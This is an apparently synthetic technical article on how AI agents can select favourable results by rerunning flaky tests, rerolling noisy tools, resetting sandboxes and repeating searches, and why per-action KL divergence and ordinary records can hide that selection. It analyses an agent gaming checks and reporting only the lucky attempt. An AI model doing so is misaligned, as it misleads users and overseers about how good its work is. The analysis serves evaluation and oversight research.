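# Hidden optimization through retries, environment resets and resampled tool outputs

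## Background: agents, chance in their tools, and how selection is measured

Hidden optimization through retries is a form of selection that arises when an AI agent repeats a step whose result depends partly on chance. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and software tools carry them out. The agent might rerun a failing test, reset its workspace or repeat a search, and move on only when the result suits the task. It then keeps the most favourable of several results, and anyone who takes that result as typical will overrate the agent's work. Each action may look ordinary, so a reviewer who checks the actions one at a time can miss the selection.

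### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same short loop, which Bolin explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends a prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so the model can see its earlier actions and their results when it chooses its next action, at least until the conversation grows too long and the software replaces it with a shorter version. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

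Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, gets three passes and reports success. The second run makes sense because the code has changed. If the tests are noisy, an agent could also get a failure, run the tests again without editing anything, get a pass and report success. The test commands would be the same, but the second run would be an outcome-dependent retry, a new attempt made only because the last result was unwelcome.

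Researchers usually model the loop between an agent and its environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the world it acts on. In the notation of *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the history hₜ holds what the agent has observed and done up to step t, and the policy π gives a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each possible next action aₜ. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes the environment separately, with a distribution P(· | sₜ, aₜ) over the next observation, where sₜ is the state of the world, most of it hidden from the agent. A run alternates between drawing an action from π and drawing an observation from P.

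The policy controls only the actions. It cannot make a noisy test pass, but it can rerun the test and choose when to stop.

### Where chance enters

Some of the chance comes from the model. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, but in practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors and can change which token is likeliest. All of this counts as randomness in the policy, since a policy may be a random rule.

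An environment draw is one chance outcome that a tool, test, simulator, search engine or sandbox (an isolated workspace where an agent can run code without affecting other systems) produces. Simulators, the plainest case, usually take their chance events from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same events, so an agent that can change the seed can get a new draw at any time.

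Software tests are less obviously random, but some both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Programmers call these tests flaky. Berndt, Nochta and Bach (2026), in *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA*, studied them in a large commercial database system. SAP had run about 35,000 tests 100 times each on one unchanged build, and 652 gave mixed results. The researchers also examined 47 code changes intended to fix flaky tests. Eight dealt with time limits, seven with processes running at the same time and six with waiting for another process to finish. Only two concerned deliberate randomness, though the researchers could not classify 13 of the 47. Timing therefore seems to matter much more than deliberate randomness. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) adds that a test's code is often not enough to determine whether the test is flaky, because the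 answer depends on where the test runs. An agent that reads a test file, or a person who reviews the agent's work, may therefore be unable to tell that a rerun could give a different result by chance.

Search engines can also return different results for the same query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) sent 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment, from the same type of device and the same place, and compared the two lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.78 for ordinary Google search and 0.46 for Google's Gemini model. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training research agents, found noticeable differences between near-simultaneous searches, and larger ones when it repeated 100 queries about a week apart. The differences after a week combine chance with real changes to the web.

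The sandbox also adds noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve at a computer's command line. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under strict memory limits, because a brief spike in memory use could kill the workspace, and 0.5% without limits. Success rates differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the loosest set-up. Luck explains only part of that gap, because extra memory also let the agent try more memory-intensive methods.

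In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined effect of randomness in the model and the environment by running each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than its worst. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. These figures do not separate the two sources of randomness. Retrying has honest uses, since a program that passes a sound set of tests on the fifth attempt still works. But when the check is noisy, retrying improves the result without improving the work.

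### Base policies and KL divergence

The base policy is the reference for measuring how far an agent's behaviour has moved. It is often the same language model before some further round of training. For example, after a failed test, the base policy might rerun the test with probability 0.5 and read the error message with probability 0.5, while the trained agent reruns the test with probability 0.9 and reads the message with probability 0.1.

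The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, turns such a difference into a number. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. For the two policies above, with the agent as P and the base policy as Q, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. It would be zero if the policies agreed exactly, and infinite if the agent sometimes did a thing that the base policy never does. The order matters: with the base policy as P the same pair gives 0.511 nats.

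An observer trying to tell whether the agent is the base policy gains, on average, 0.368 nats of evidence against that idea from each such decision, or 3.68 nats from ten. Developers can compute this running total, called the per-action KL, from the model's own probabilities without knowing anything about the tools. But the same formula works for any two distributions, including distributions of test results, and comparing results can give a very different answer from comparing actions.

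### Best-of-n and the running example

Best-of-n means taking n draws and keeping the one that scores highest. A single roll of a die gives a six with probability 1/6, or 16.7%, and averages 3.5. The better of two rolls of the same die is a six with probability 1 − (5/6)² = 30.6% and averages 4.47. In work on language models, the draws are usually n answers from a reference policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) is one of several analyses of how far the kept answer moves from the reference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds this distance by log n − (n−1)/n nats. An agent that repeats a tool call and keeps the best result applies the same procedure to its environment.

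The natural comparison for such an agent is the one-draw baseline, which is the distribution of results it would get if it had to keep the environment's first draw.

Take an agent that has written a faulty program, and a noisy check that the faulty program passes by luck with probability 0.05. The agent may run the check up to 20 times and stops at the first pass. Under the one-draw baseline a pass has probability 5%. With 20 independent runs, the chance that every one fails is 0.95²⁰ = 35.8%, so the chance of at least one pass is

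1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64.2%.

The chance is already 22.6% after five runs and 40.1% after ten, and it crosses one half at the fourteenth. On average the agent stops after 12.8 runs. Stopping early changes the cost but not the outcome, because a check with only two results has nothing better to offer than a pass; the agent ends up exactly where best-of-20 would have put it. (The figure 0.05 is also the customary threshold for statistical significance, so the same sum turns up in discussions of p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks significant.)

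This calculation depends on the attempts being independent. If every task that Bjarnason and colleagues set had offered the same independent 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have solved about 88% of the tasks, far more than the 52.9% they observed. Agents nearly always solve some tasks and hardly ever solve others, so an average success rate is a poor predictor of whether one more attempt at a particular task will succeed. The example avoids this problem by using a single check with a fixed, known probability.

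### Selection in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure selection in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and finds the fraction p of a reference distribution that is at least as good as the outcome that occurred. That outcome counts as log₂(1/p) bits, so each additional bit halves p. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has p = 1/4 and counts as 2 bits, while a one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20. In the running example, a pass is in the best 5% of the one-draw baseline, so it counts as log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. A failure counts as 0 because every possible result is at least as good.

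The count uses only the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. The 2023 essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that includes these differences. It mentions that Alex Altair, who had worked on the same problem, ran into a difficulty with scale, because multiplying every value by ten changes the measured amount of optimization but not the agent's preferences. If a check can only pass or fail, there are no further differences to measure, so the simple count is enough.

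The choice of reference distribution is harder to settle. SAP HANA's test system reruns a failed test three times and accepts it if any rerun passes, as Berndt and colleagues describe. Everyone who works with that system can know that a pass means "at least one pass in up to four runs", and the matching reference for the faulty program is a pass rate of 18.5%. The same pass is worth a different number of bits under each rule:

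| Reference distribution | Chance of a pass | Bits in a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 4.32 |
| Up to four runs | 18.5% | 2.43 |
| Up to twenty runs | 64.2% | 0.64 |

If the reference already includes twenty tries, retries add almost nothing to the measured selection. Yudkowsky noticed more generally that people give little credit for a solution they find obvious, because their own ability is part of the standard they measure against. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* commented that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. This is less difficult for retries. Someone who reads "the check passed" with no further detail will normally picture one run, so one draw is the right baseline unless the reader has been told otherwise.

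A comment under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the measure does not account for the number of trials. An agent that runs the check once and gets lucky scores 4.32 bits, the same as one that needed nineteen reruns, even though no selection took place in the first case. The two procedures do differ on average. A single run yields 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 bits, and up to twenty runs yield 0.642 × 4.32 = 2.77 bits. But the average depends on how many runs the agent was prepared to make, which cannot be determined from a single pass.

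The number of attempts has to come from a record, and the usual records are incomplete. The agent's context holds the failed attempts only until the software shortens the conversation. The final message to the user may mention only the attempt that passed. Anthropic's software returns a count of turns at the end of a run, where a turn is one cycle of the agent's loop, but a single turn can contain several tool calls, and a single command can run a test many times. Assessing any favourable result from an agent therefore requires finding out how much selection took place and who, if anyone, counted it.

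## How reruns, rerolls, resets and repeated searches select results

An agent can get another draw from its environment in four main ways, which differ in what varies, what prompts another attempt and what appears in the final record.

| Route | What varies | What prompts another attempt | What the agent keeps | What the final record usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a command or test | Timing, network, order of processes | A failure | The first pass | "Tests pass" |
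| Rerolling a tool | Random seed, measurement noise, a grader's verdict | A low score | The best score | One score |
| Resetting a sandbox | Events after the saved state | A run that went badly | The state after the good run | A workspace with no sign of earlier runs |
| Repeating a search | Results and their order | No source that supports the claim | The supporting source | One citation |

### Rerunning a failing test

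Programmers were rerunning flaky tests long before agents were, so the best figures come from human software development. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of transitions from pass to fail involved a flaky test. An average project had around 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so a team could expect to investigate about 15 failures each time.

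Rerunning is a reasonable response to that much noise, and Google offered an option to do it automatically. Programmers could also mark a test as flaky, in which case it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. This rule greatly reduces false alarms but lets more faulty programs pass. A sound program that fails a single run by bad luck with probability 0.05 fails three times in a row with probability 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But the faulty program of the running example, which passes a single run by good luck with probability 0.05, now passes with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

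*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined about 4.88 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects that use GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Of these builds, 155,488 were rerun at least once. In 102,878 cases, the first run had been waiting for a project maintainer's approval, so the rerun was not a response to an unwelcome result. Of the remaining 52,610 builds, 67.73% were flaky, meaning that some part of the build both failed and succeeded on the same code. More than 10,000 builds needed at least two reruns before the outcome changed, and the maximum was 20.

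Developers tend to rerun builds they already suspect, so the 67.73% is not a general rate of flakiness. At least 0.73% of all builds were flaky, and the true share could be higher because some of the others might also have changed on a second run. Flaky tests, network failures and problems downloading other software were among the most common causes, so many of the reruns probably corrected a false failure. A changed outcome shows that chance played a part, but it doesn't show which result was right.

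Manual reruns are widespread. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an earlier study of Travis CI, a continuous integration service, where developers restarted 1.72% of builds by hand and nearly half of those builds then succeeded. At one large game producer, developers manually reran at least one job for 31% of code changes.

Agents may also be adding more flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used automatic code analysis to flag tests that might be flaky, and found a rate of 0.435 for tests written by agents and 0.301 for tests written by people. The agents' tests relied more on random values and on reading and writing files. A flagged test isn't necessarily flaky, but an agent that writes a test and reruns it until it passes could be exploiting noise it introduced itself.

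GitHub Actions stores an attempt number with each build, so anyone who looks can see whether a build passed on its first attempt or its third. An agent that reruns a test from the command line in its own sandbox leaves no such record unless someone has set up a counter.

### Rerolling a noisy tool

Many tools return a score instead of a pass or a fail, so an agent can rerun them and select the best result even when nothing has failed. The simplest way is to run a simulation under twenty random seeds and report the best run. A less obvious way is to time a program repeatedly and report the fastest time, which depends partly on what else the machine was doing.

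*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster, measured how much its results vary by judging 173 finished programs twice more without changing them. The typical program's measured speedup varied by about 3%. Ten programs also switched between correct and incorrect, seven because their numerical output fell just inside the permitted error in one judgment and just outside it in the other, and three because they failed to run once. If the timing errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 readings lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that kept the best of 20 would make a program with 3% variation look about 5.6% faster than it is. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) criticises two existing benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, for timing each program only once per task. Timing a program once gives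 a noisy result, but the result is biased only if the agent can submit the same program again and keep the better time.

*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a group of agents that sped up three small programs for a new AI chip over 12 days in September 2026, as a competition entry. Late in the run, to deal with noisy measurements, the system compared each new version with the current best in 11 pairs of runs and accepted it only if the average gain was at least 1.64 times its standard error. If the amount of noise were known, a version with no real gain would pass this test 5% of the time. Estimating the noise from only 11 pairs raises this to about 7%. The test works fairly well for one candidate, but the system could run up to 36 agents at once, and among ten candidates with no real gain, the chance that at least one passes is about even. The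 system also required an estimated gain of at least 0.5%, which would stop some of them. The competition's public board showed each team's best result, but as a safeguard, the official evaluation reran the team's last submission. The rerun is as noisy as the earlier measurements, but it isn't selected for being high.

Language models that grade other models' work are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models to judge the same material three times each. On a benchmark where the judge chooses the better of two conversations or declares a tie, the most consistent of the three, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Overall scores can remain stable despite this, because individual verdicts can change in both directions and nearly cancel out. When *DR Tulu* had GPT-4.1 grade the same outputs twice on three benchmarks,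 no overall score moved by more than 1.4 points. An agent that resubmits one answer until the grader approves can still benefit from the inconsistency, because it needs only one verdict to change in its favour.

### Restoring a sandbox and trying again

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a sandbox's state. A rollback returns the sandbox to that state, and a fork starts several copies from it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why agent developers want these operations to be fast. Best-of-n needs n copies of the same starting state. Tree search, in which an agent tries several lines of action and abandons those that go badly, needs to return to points in the middle of a run. Training also starts many runs from one state.

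Restoring a sandbox is difficult because its state includes the memory of running programs as well as the files. The version-control program Git can restore the files, but a running program may still rely on file contents that no longer exist. One remedy is to copy the files back, restart everything and repeat all the earlier actions, which took 14.2 seconds in the DeltaBox paper's measurements. DeltaBox instead saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. It freezes the current layer of files and puts a new layer on top, so it can roll back the files by switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, from which it can start new copies. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 milliseconds for E2B, an existing sandbox system.

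In the running example, twenty attempts require nineteen resets, which would take about four and a half minutes by the slow method and 35 milliseconds with DeltaBox. If the check itself is quick, the time required no longer does much to discourage retries.

Commercial tools offer similar functions. Sprites, a sandbox service for coding agents that Fly.io launched in January 2026, has checkpoint and restore as a main feature (Willison, 2026, *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*). Its *Checkpoints API* lets a program list the saved states and restore any of them. Before each new user request, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the files it has edited, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code lets the model use what happened in the failed attempt, while restoring the conversation too removes that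 attempt from its context. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also hides undone requests from the model but keeps them in a log, according to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*. A log inside a sandbox would disappear when the sandbox was restored to an earlier state.

A reset does not always produce a new random draw. Restoring a complete snapshot of a simulator also restores the state of its random number generator, so the same actions lead to the same events. The result can change only if the agent acts differently or if something outside the snapshot, such as the network or the clock, has changed.

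*Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier system for playing video games, used such exact repetition. It kept an archive of game states and the sequence of actions that led to each. It chose a state from the archive, returned to it, explored from there with some randomness and added any new states it found. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further. Its system returned to a state by restoring the simulator, and replaced a stored sequence whenever it found a better one to a similar state. Most of the chance came from the agent's own random moves, but the resets let the system keep every lucky sequence and build on it.

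Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that this search does not produce a policy that can cope with randomness. They therefore added a second phase, in which they trained a policy on the stored sequences in versions of the games with added randomness, then tested it without resets. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards, the trained policy averaged 43,791 points, almost four times the previous best. In *Gravitar*, the search phase had reached 13,385 points, but the trained policy scored only 7,588. Imperfect training may explain part of that drop, but a score obtained with resets does not reliably predict performance without them.

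### What a reset cannot undo

A rollback restores only what the snapshot covers. *Cordon* (2026), a system for controlling agents' tool use, separates local changes, which it can reverse, from effects on the outside world such as messages and network requests, which it can only delay, audit or compensate for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives sending an email as an example of an action that cannot be undone, and requires explicit permission for such actions. Purchases are only partly reversible. If an agent makes a payment or rents a computer by mistake, *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) identifies only two remedies: a compensating action, such as a refund, and an identifier that lets the outside service recognise a repeated request.

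The identifier works only if the agent sends the same one again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. After a restore to a point just before a payment, the agent wrote a new identifier, and the bank treated the request as a second payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. The experiment was small and used one agent, but the researchers also found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 agent frameworks. Few developers seem to have dealt with the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that 27 offered any way to roll back.

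Even local resets can be incomplete. Claude Code does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands, and ADK does not restore data shared across a user's sessions. A second attempt may then start from a different state than the first. If the first attempt created a database record that the test requires, the second can pass because the record is already there, so the pass is weak evidence that the program works. Leftover changes can also be useful, because an extra charge or an entry in an outside server's log may be the only evidence that an earlier attempt happened.

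### Repeating a search until a source appears

*DR Tulu* compared repeated Google searches and found that two near-simultaneous searches shared on average 7.67 of their top ten results, while searches a week apart shared 6.01. An immediate repeat therefore brings up two or three new results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) attributes day-to-day changes both to the web and to the search company, which can alter its ranking without notice. It recommends saving the raw results so that later runs can reuse them.

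Differences between runs build up over a whole research task. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research agent the same question about cybersecurity ten times. A typical report cited 79 web pages, but two reports usually shared only one or two. The organisations, products and other names in the reports overlapped more, with a median Jaccard similarity of 0.12, and the tenth report was still adding new names. The study covers one system and one question, and its results cannot be used to separate randomness in the search engine from randomness in the model. Two web addresses may also lead to the same source. Even so, a person or program that reran such an agent until it found support for a particular claim would have many pages to draw from.

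Searching again is good practice when the first query missed the subject. It becomes selection when the agent judges the results by whether they support a claim and stops at the first page that does. A reader who checks the citation may find it accurate, and could detect the selection only by knowing which pages the agent saw and passed over.

Rewording a query usually brings up more new material than repeating it. Part of the change then comes from the agent's choice of words and part from the search engine. Even if the engine had no randomness, an agent could still select results by trying different wordings until one returned the page it was searching for.

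### Retries after errors and timeouts

Some retries are unrelated to the content of the result. The *DR Tulu* project ran out of credit with its search provider several times while training its research agent, and the model retried the failed calls. The failures did not depend on what the searches would have found, so the retries favoured no particular finding. The GitHub reruns that followed a maintainer's approval are also retries of this kind.

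Timeouts need more care, because bad runs may take longer than good ones. A faulty program can hang, for instance. Let p be the probability that a run would pass if it had unlimited time, and suppose that a share a of the passing runs and a share b of the failing runs exceed the time limit. An agent that retries only after a timeout, and accepts the first run that finishes whatever the result, gets a pass with probability

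p(1 − a) / [ p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b) ].

If a and b are equal, this is p, and the retries don't affect which results are selected. In the running example, p = 0.05. Suppose that passing runs never time out. If half of the failing runs do, the chance of a pass rises to 9.5%, and if 80% of them do, it rises to 20.8%. The agent never rejects a failure it has seen, but the time limit removes many failures before the agent can see them. If passing runs are slower and time out more often than failing ones, retrying after timeouts lowers the chance of a pass below the one-draw baseline.

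Leaving failed runs out of an average has the same effect as retrying them. *KEET* (2026), which used language models to speed up programs for graphics processors, allowed three retries per attempt and excluded attempts that still had no valid code. Its speedup figures therefore cover only the attempts that produced valid code, so someone making a single attempt should expect a smaller speedup.

### Keeping the best result or combining them all

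Repeated measurement reduces noise if every result counts. Suppose an agent runs the noisy check on the faulty program three times. If one pass is enough, the program is accepted with probability 14.3%. If a majority of runs must pass, the probability is 0.7%. If the agent reports the share of runs that passed, that share averages 5%, the same as for a single run. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments on judging whether summaries were factually consistent, a majority vote over three runs improved all three judges, with Qwen 3's accuracy rising from 79.4% to 80.6%.

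Keeping the best result is sensible when the score reflects real differences in quality. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each program's score was the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. The best of three rule-abiding attempts, chosen on one set of flights, beat a single attempt by 0.0081 on a million flights that no agent had seen. Rebuilding the same model from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so the attempts differed in quality and selection could pick out a better one.

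The same study also shows how selection can mislead. On flights from the following year, the models kept only a third of their gain over the starting program. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using the data, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs, so choosing by score alone would have selected a run that broke the rules.

### Retries that the surrounding software makes

An agent's own retries appear in its transcript as repeated commands, which a reviewer can count. The software around the agent can also retry. For example, ADK documents a plugin called Restate that automatically retries tool calls and, after a crash, resumes from the last recorded step. Resuming reuses the stored results of finished steps, but retrying a call may well resample its output.

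Software that reruns a test whenever it fails selects for passing results just as strongly as an agent that reruns it deliberately. But when the software reruns the test, the agent may issue one command and receive one result, and it cannot report attempts it never saw.

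## Why divergence measured per action leaves the selection out

Developers can compute per-action KL without knowing anything about the tools because the randomness in the tools cancels out. But retries select among those random outcomes, so per-action KL can be close to zero even when most of an agent's passes are due to luck.

### How the environment terms cancel

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the probability of a run as a product of policy terms and environment terms. Let hₜ be the history before action aₜ, and oₜ the observation that follows. The probability of a run τ under the policy π is then

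P(τ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where the product runs over all steps. The agent cannot see the full state of the world, so P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) averages over the states that fit the history. This average is the same for every policy that acts on the history alone.

For a base policy π₀ in the same environment, the formula is the same except that π₀ replaces π. In the running example, an agent that always retries fails twice and then passes with probability 0.95 × 1 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.0451. A base policy that retries half the time produces the same run with probability 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0113. The ratio is exactly 4, or 1/0.5², and depends only on the two decisions to retry. It would still be 4 if the check passed by luck 1% or 50% of the time.

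The same cancellation happens in every run, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of terms ln( π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ) ). Averaging over the agent's runs gives

D(agent's runs ‖ base policy's runs) = E[ Σ D( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π₀(· | hₜ) ) ],

where E is the average over the agent's runs. The right-hand side is the per-action KL. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this identity for a model that interacts repeatedly with a random environment, and mention tool use as one application. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the same cancellation and adds that the policy still affects which states come later. Chance in the tools therefore matters indirectly, by deciding which histories the agent faces and how often it has to choose.

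### What the sum does bound

It would be wrong to conclude that retries escape per-action KL altogether. The final result of a run is a function of the run, and the data-processing inequality applies to any such function: the KL divergence between two distributions cannot grow when the same function is applied to both. *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022), a physics paper, explains this as the fact that processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Therefore

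D(agent's final results ‖ base policy's final results) ≤ per-action KL.

If the per-action KL is small, the agent's results must be distributed much like the base policy's, however noisy the tools are and however often the agent retries. But this guarantee only applies to a base policy that acts in the same environment and can retry as freely. It doesn't limit how far the agent's results can be from the one-draw baseline.

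The bound can also be very loose. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups a model's responses by outcome and splits the total KL divergence into the divergence between the outcomes and the average divergence between responses with the same outcome. For retries, the second part includes differences in how many attempts a pass took. Per-action KL counts these differences even when they are not visible in the final result.

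### Base policies that retry at different rates

Suppose the agent and the base policy write the same faulty program and can each run the same noisy check up to 20 times, stopping at the first pass. After a failure, the agent always retries, while the base policy retries with probability q and otherwise submits the failing program.

Each retry adds ln(1/q) to the per-action KL, where q is the base policy's probability of retrying after a failure. The agent makes 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁹ = 11.83 retries on average, so the expected total is 11.83 · ln(1/q). The base policy passes with probability 0.05 · (1 − (0.95q)²⁰) / (1 − 0.95q), compared with 64.2% for the agent.

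| Base policy's chance of retrying (q) | Base policy's chance of ending with a pass | Per-action KL (nats) | KL between the agent's and the base policy's final results (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 59.4% | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 33.0% | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 8.20 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 5% | infinite | 1.29 |

The agent behaves identically in all five rows, and its final results differ from the one-draw baseline by 1.29 nats, the divergence between a pass rate of 64.2% and one of 5%. But the per-action KL ranges from zero to infinity across the rows.

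With q = 0.99, a developer would measure 0.12 nats and could reasonably report that training had barely changed the agent. That would be true, because the base policy already turns a 5% chance of a pass into 59.4%. With q = 0.5, the per-action KL is instead too high, at more than six times the divergence from one draw, mostly because the base policy averages fewer than two attempts and the agent averages nearly thirteen. The two measures agree only when q is about 0.90, and that agreement is a coincidence of the numbers in this example.

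A base policy that never retries produces the one-draw baseline, but it assigns zero probability to the agent's retries. The per-action KL is therefore infinite, and the inequality holds trivially because 1.29 is finite.

A developer has to measure how often a real agent's base policy retries to know which row describes that agent. A base policy that learned from programmers' records may well retry often, since programmers do. The base policy can also change during development. If developers use a newly trained model as the reference for the next round of training, any retrying habit it has just learned becomes part of the reference, and the measured divergence starts again from zero.

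Retries by the surrounding software don't enter the per-action KL. Suppose a test runner repeats a failed check up to 20 times and returns only the last result. Any policy that issues the command once gets a pass with probability 64.2%, and two policies that both issue it once have a per-action KL of zero. If the agent has this test runner and the base policy has an ordinary one, the environment terms no longer cancel. The KL divergence between their runs then includes an extra 1.29 nats from the environment, which a developer who adds up the model's action probabilities will not see.

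### How success changes the apparent odds

Levine's tutorial, which treats the choice of actions as a problem of inference, helps to locate the missing selection. It gives each step a yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was optimal. The probability of a yes is exp(r), where r is the reward for that step and is never positive. The method then assumes that every step was optimal and works out which actions probably led there. With no prior preference among actions, the probability of a run under this assumption is proportional to

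[ product of the environment terms ] · exp(total reward).

Conditioning on success changes only the action probabilities in a deterministic environment, but in a random environment it also changes the probabilities of chance events. Runs in which the agent gets lucky become more probable, and each environment term changes from P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) to P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, success). The new terms differ from the true ones, so they do not cancel.

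The simplest case is a single run of the noisy check, with no choice of action. Counting only the runs that passed makes the check appear to pass with probability 1 instead of 0.05. The divergence is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, and all of it comes from the environment.

Levine warns that a policy derived in this way takes excessive risks, because it treats the environment as partly under its control. It values an action by the logarithm of the average of exp(value), rather than by the average value. For example, suppose a risky action leads to a value of 0 with probability 0.05 and −10 otherwise, while a safe action always gives −5. The risky action is worth −9.5 on average, but the optimistic formula values it at about −3, so the policy prefers it. Levine fixes the environment's odds at their true values and lets only the policy vary, reasoning that real agents cannot manipulate those odds. The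 environment terms then cancel again.

Resets weaken this argument. An agent that can restore its sandbox cannot change the odds of a single draw, but it can discard draws. If it keeps retrying from the same starting state until it succeeds, with no limit on attempts, the attempt it keeps is an exact sample from the lucky distribution that Levine's remedy was meant to exclude. The same is true of graded rewards if the agent keeps each run with probability exp(total reward) and otherwise resets. With a limit of 20 attempts, the agent in the running example keeps a lucky run 64.2% of the time and a failure otherwise.

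Such an agent's optimism is also partly justified. With 20 free attempts, the risky action has an average value of −3.58, which makes it better than the safe one. The risk returns when the agent has to act without resets, or when somebody relies on the result as if it came from one attempt.

How much selection a reviewer finds therefore depends on which attempts count as part of the run. A check passes at its true rate of about 5% when the record includes every failed attempt, but appears to pass 64.2% of the time when the record includes only the attempt the agent kept. Per-action KL compares complete runs, whereas the user usually receives only the kept attempt.

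### What a policy learns from lucky runs

Some training methods select successful runs on purpose. Developers collect runs from a policy, keep those that succeeded and train the model to imitate the actions in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and works out how far it moves the policy. For a state s and an action a, the new policy is

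π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the chance of eventual success after taking action a, and V(s) is the average of that chance over the actions the old policy might take. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, in proportion.

Russo uses the chi-squared divergence to measure how much the policy changes. This divergence averages the squared relative change in each action's probability. At every state, it equals the action-influence, which is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions divided by the square of Q's mean. It also equals the relative gain in the chance of success from using the new policy for one step. The policy therefore changes only to the extent that the choice of action influences success.

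In Russo's example, a policy chooses with equal probability between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. After one round of success conditioning, it chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, even though every run in the training set succeeded.

The same formula gives two different results for the noisy check. Suppose first that the policy can run the check only once, and can start it with either of two equivalent commands. Both commands pass 5% of the time, so they appear in the successful runs in the same proportions as the policy already uses them, and training doesn't change the policy. Every run in the training set passes, but the trained policy still passes only 5% of the time.

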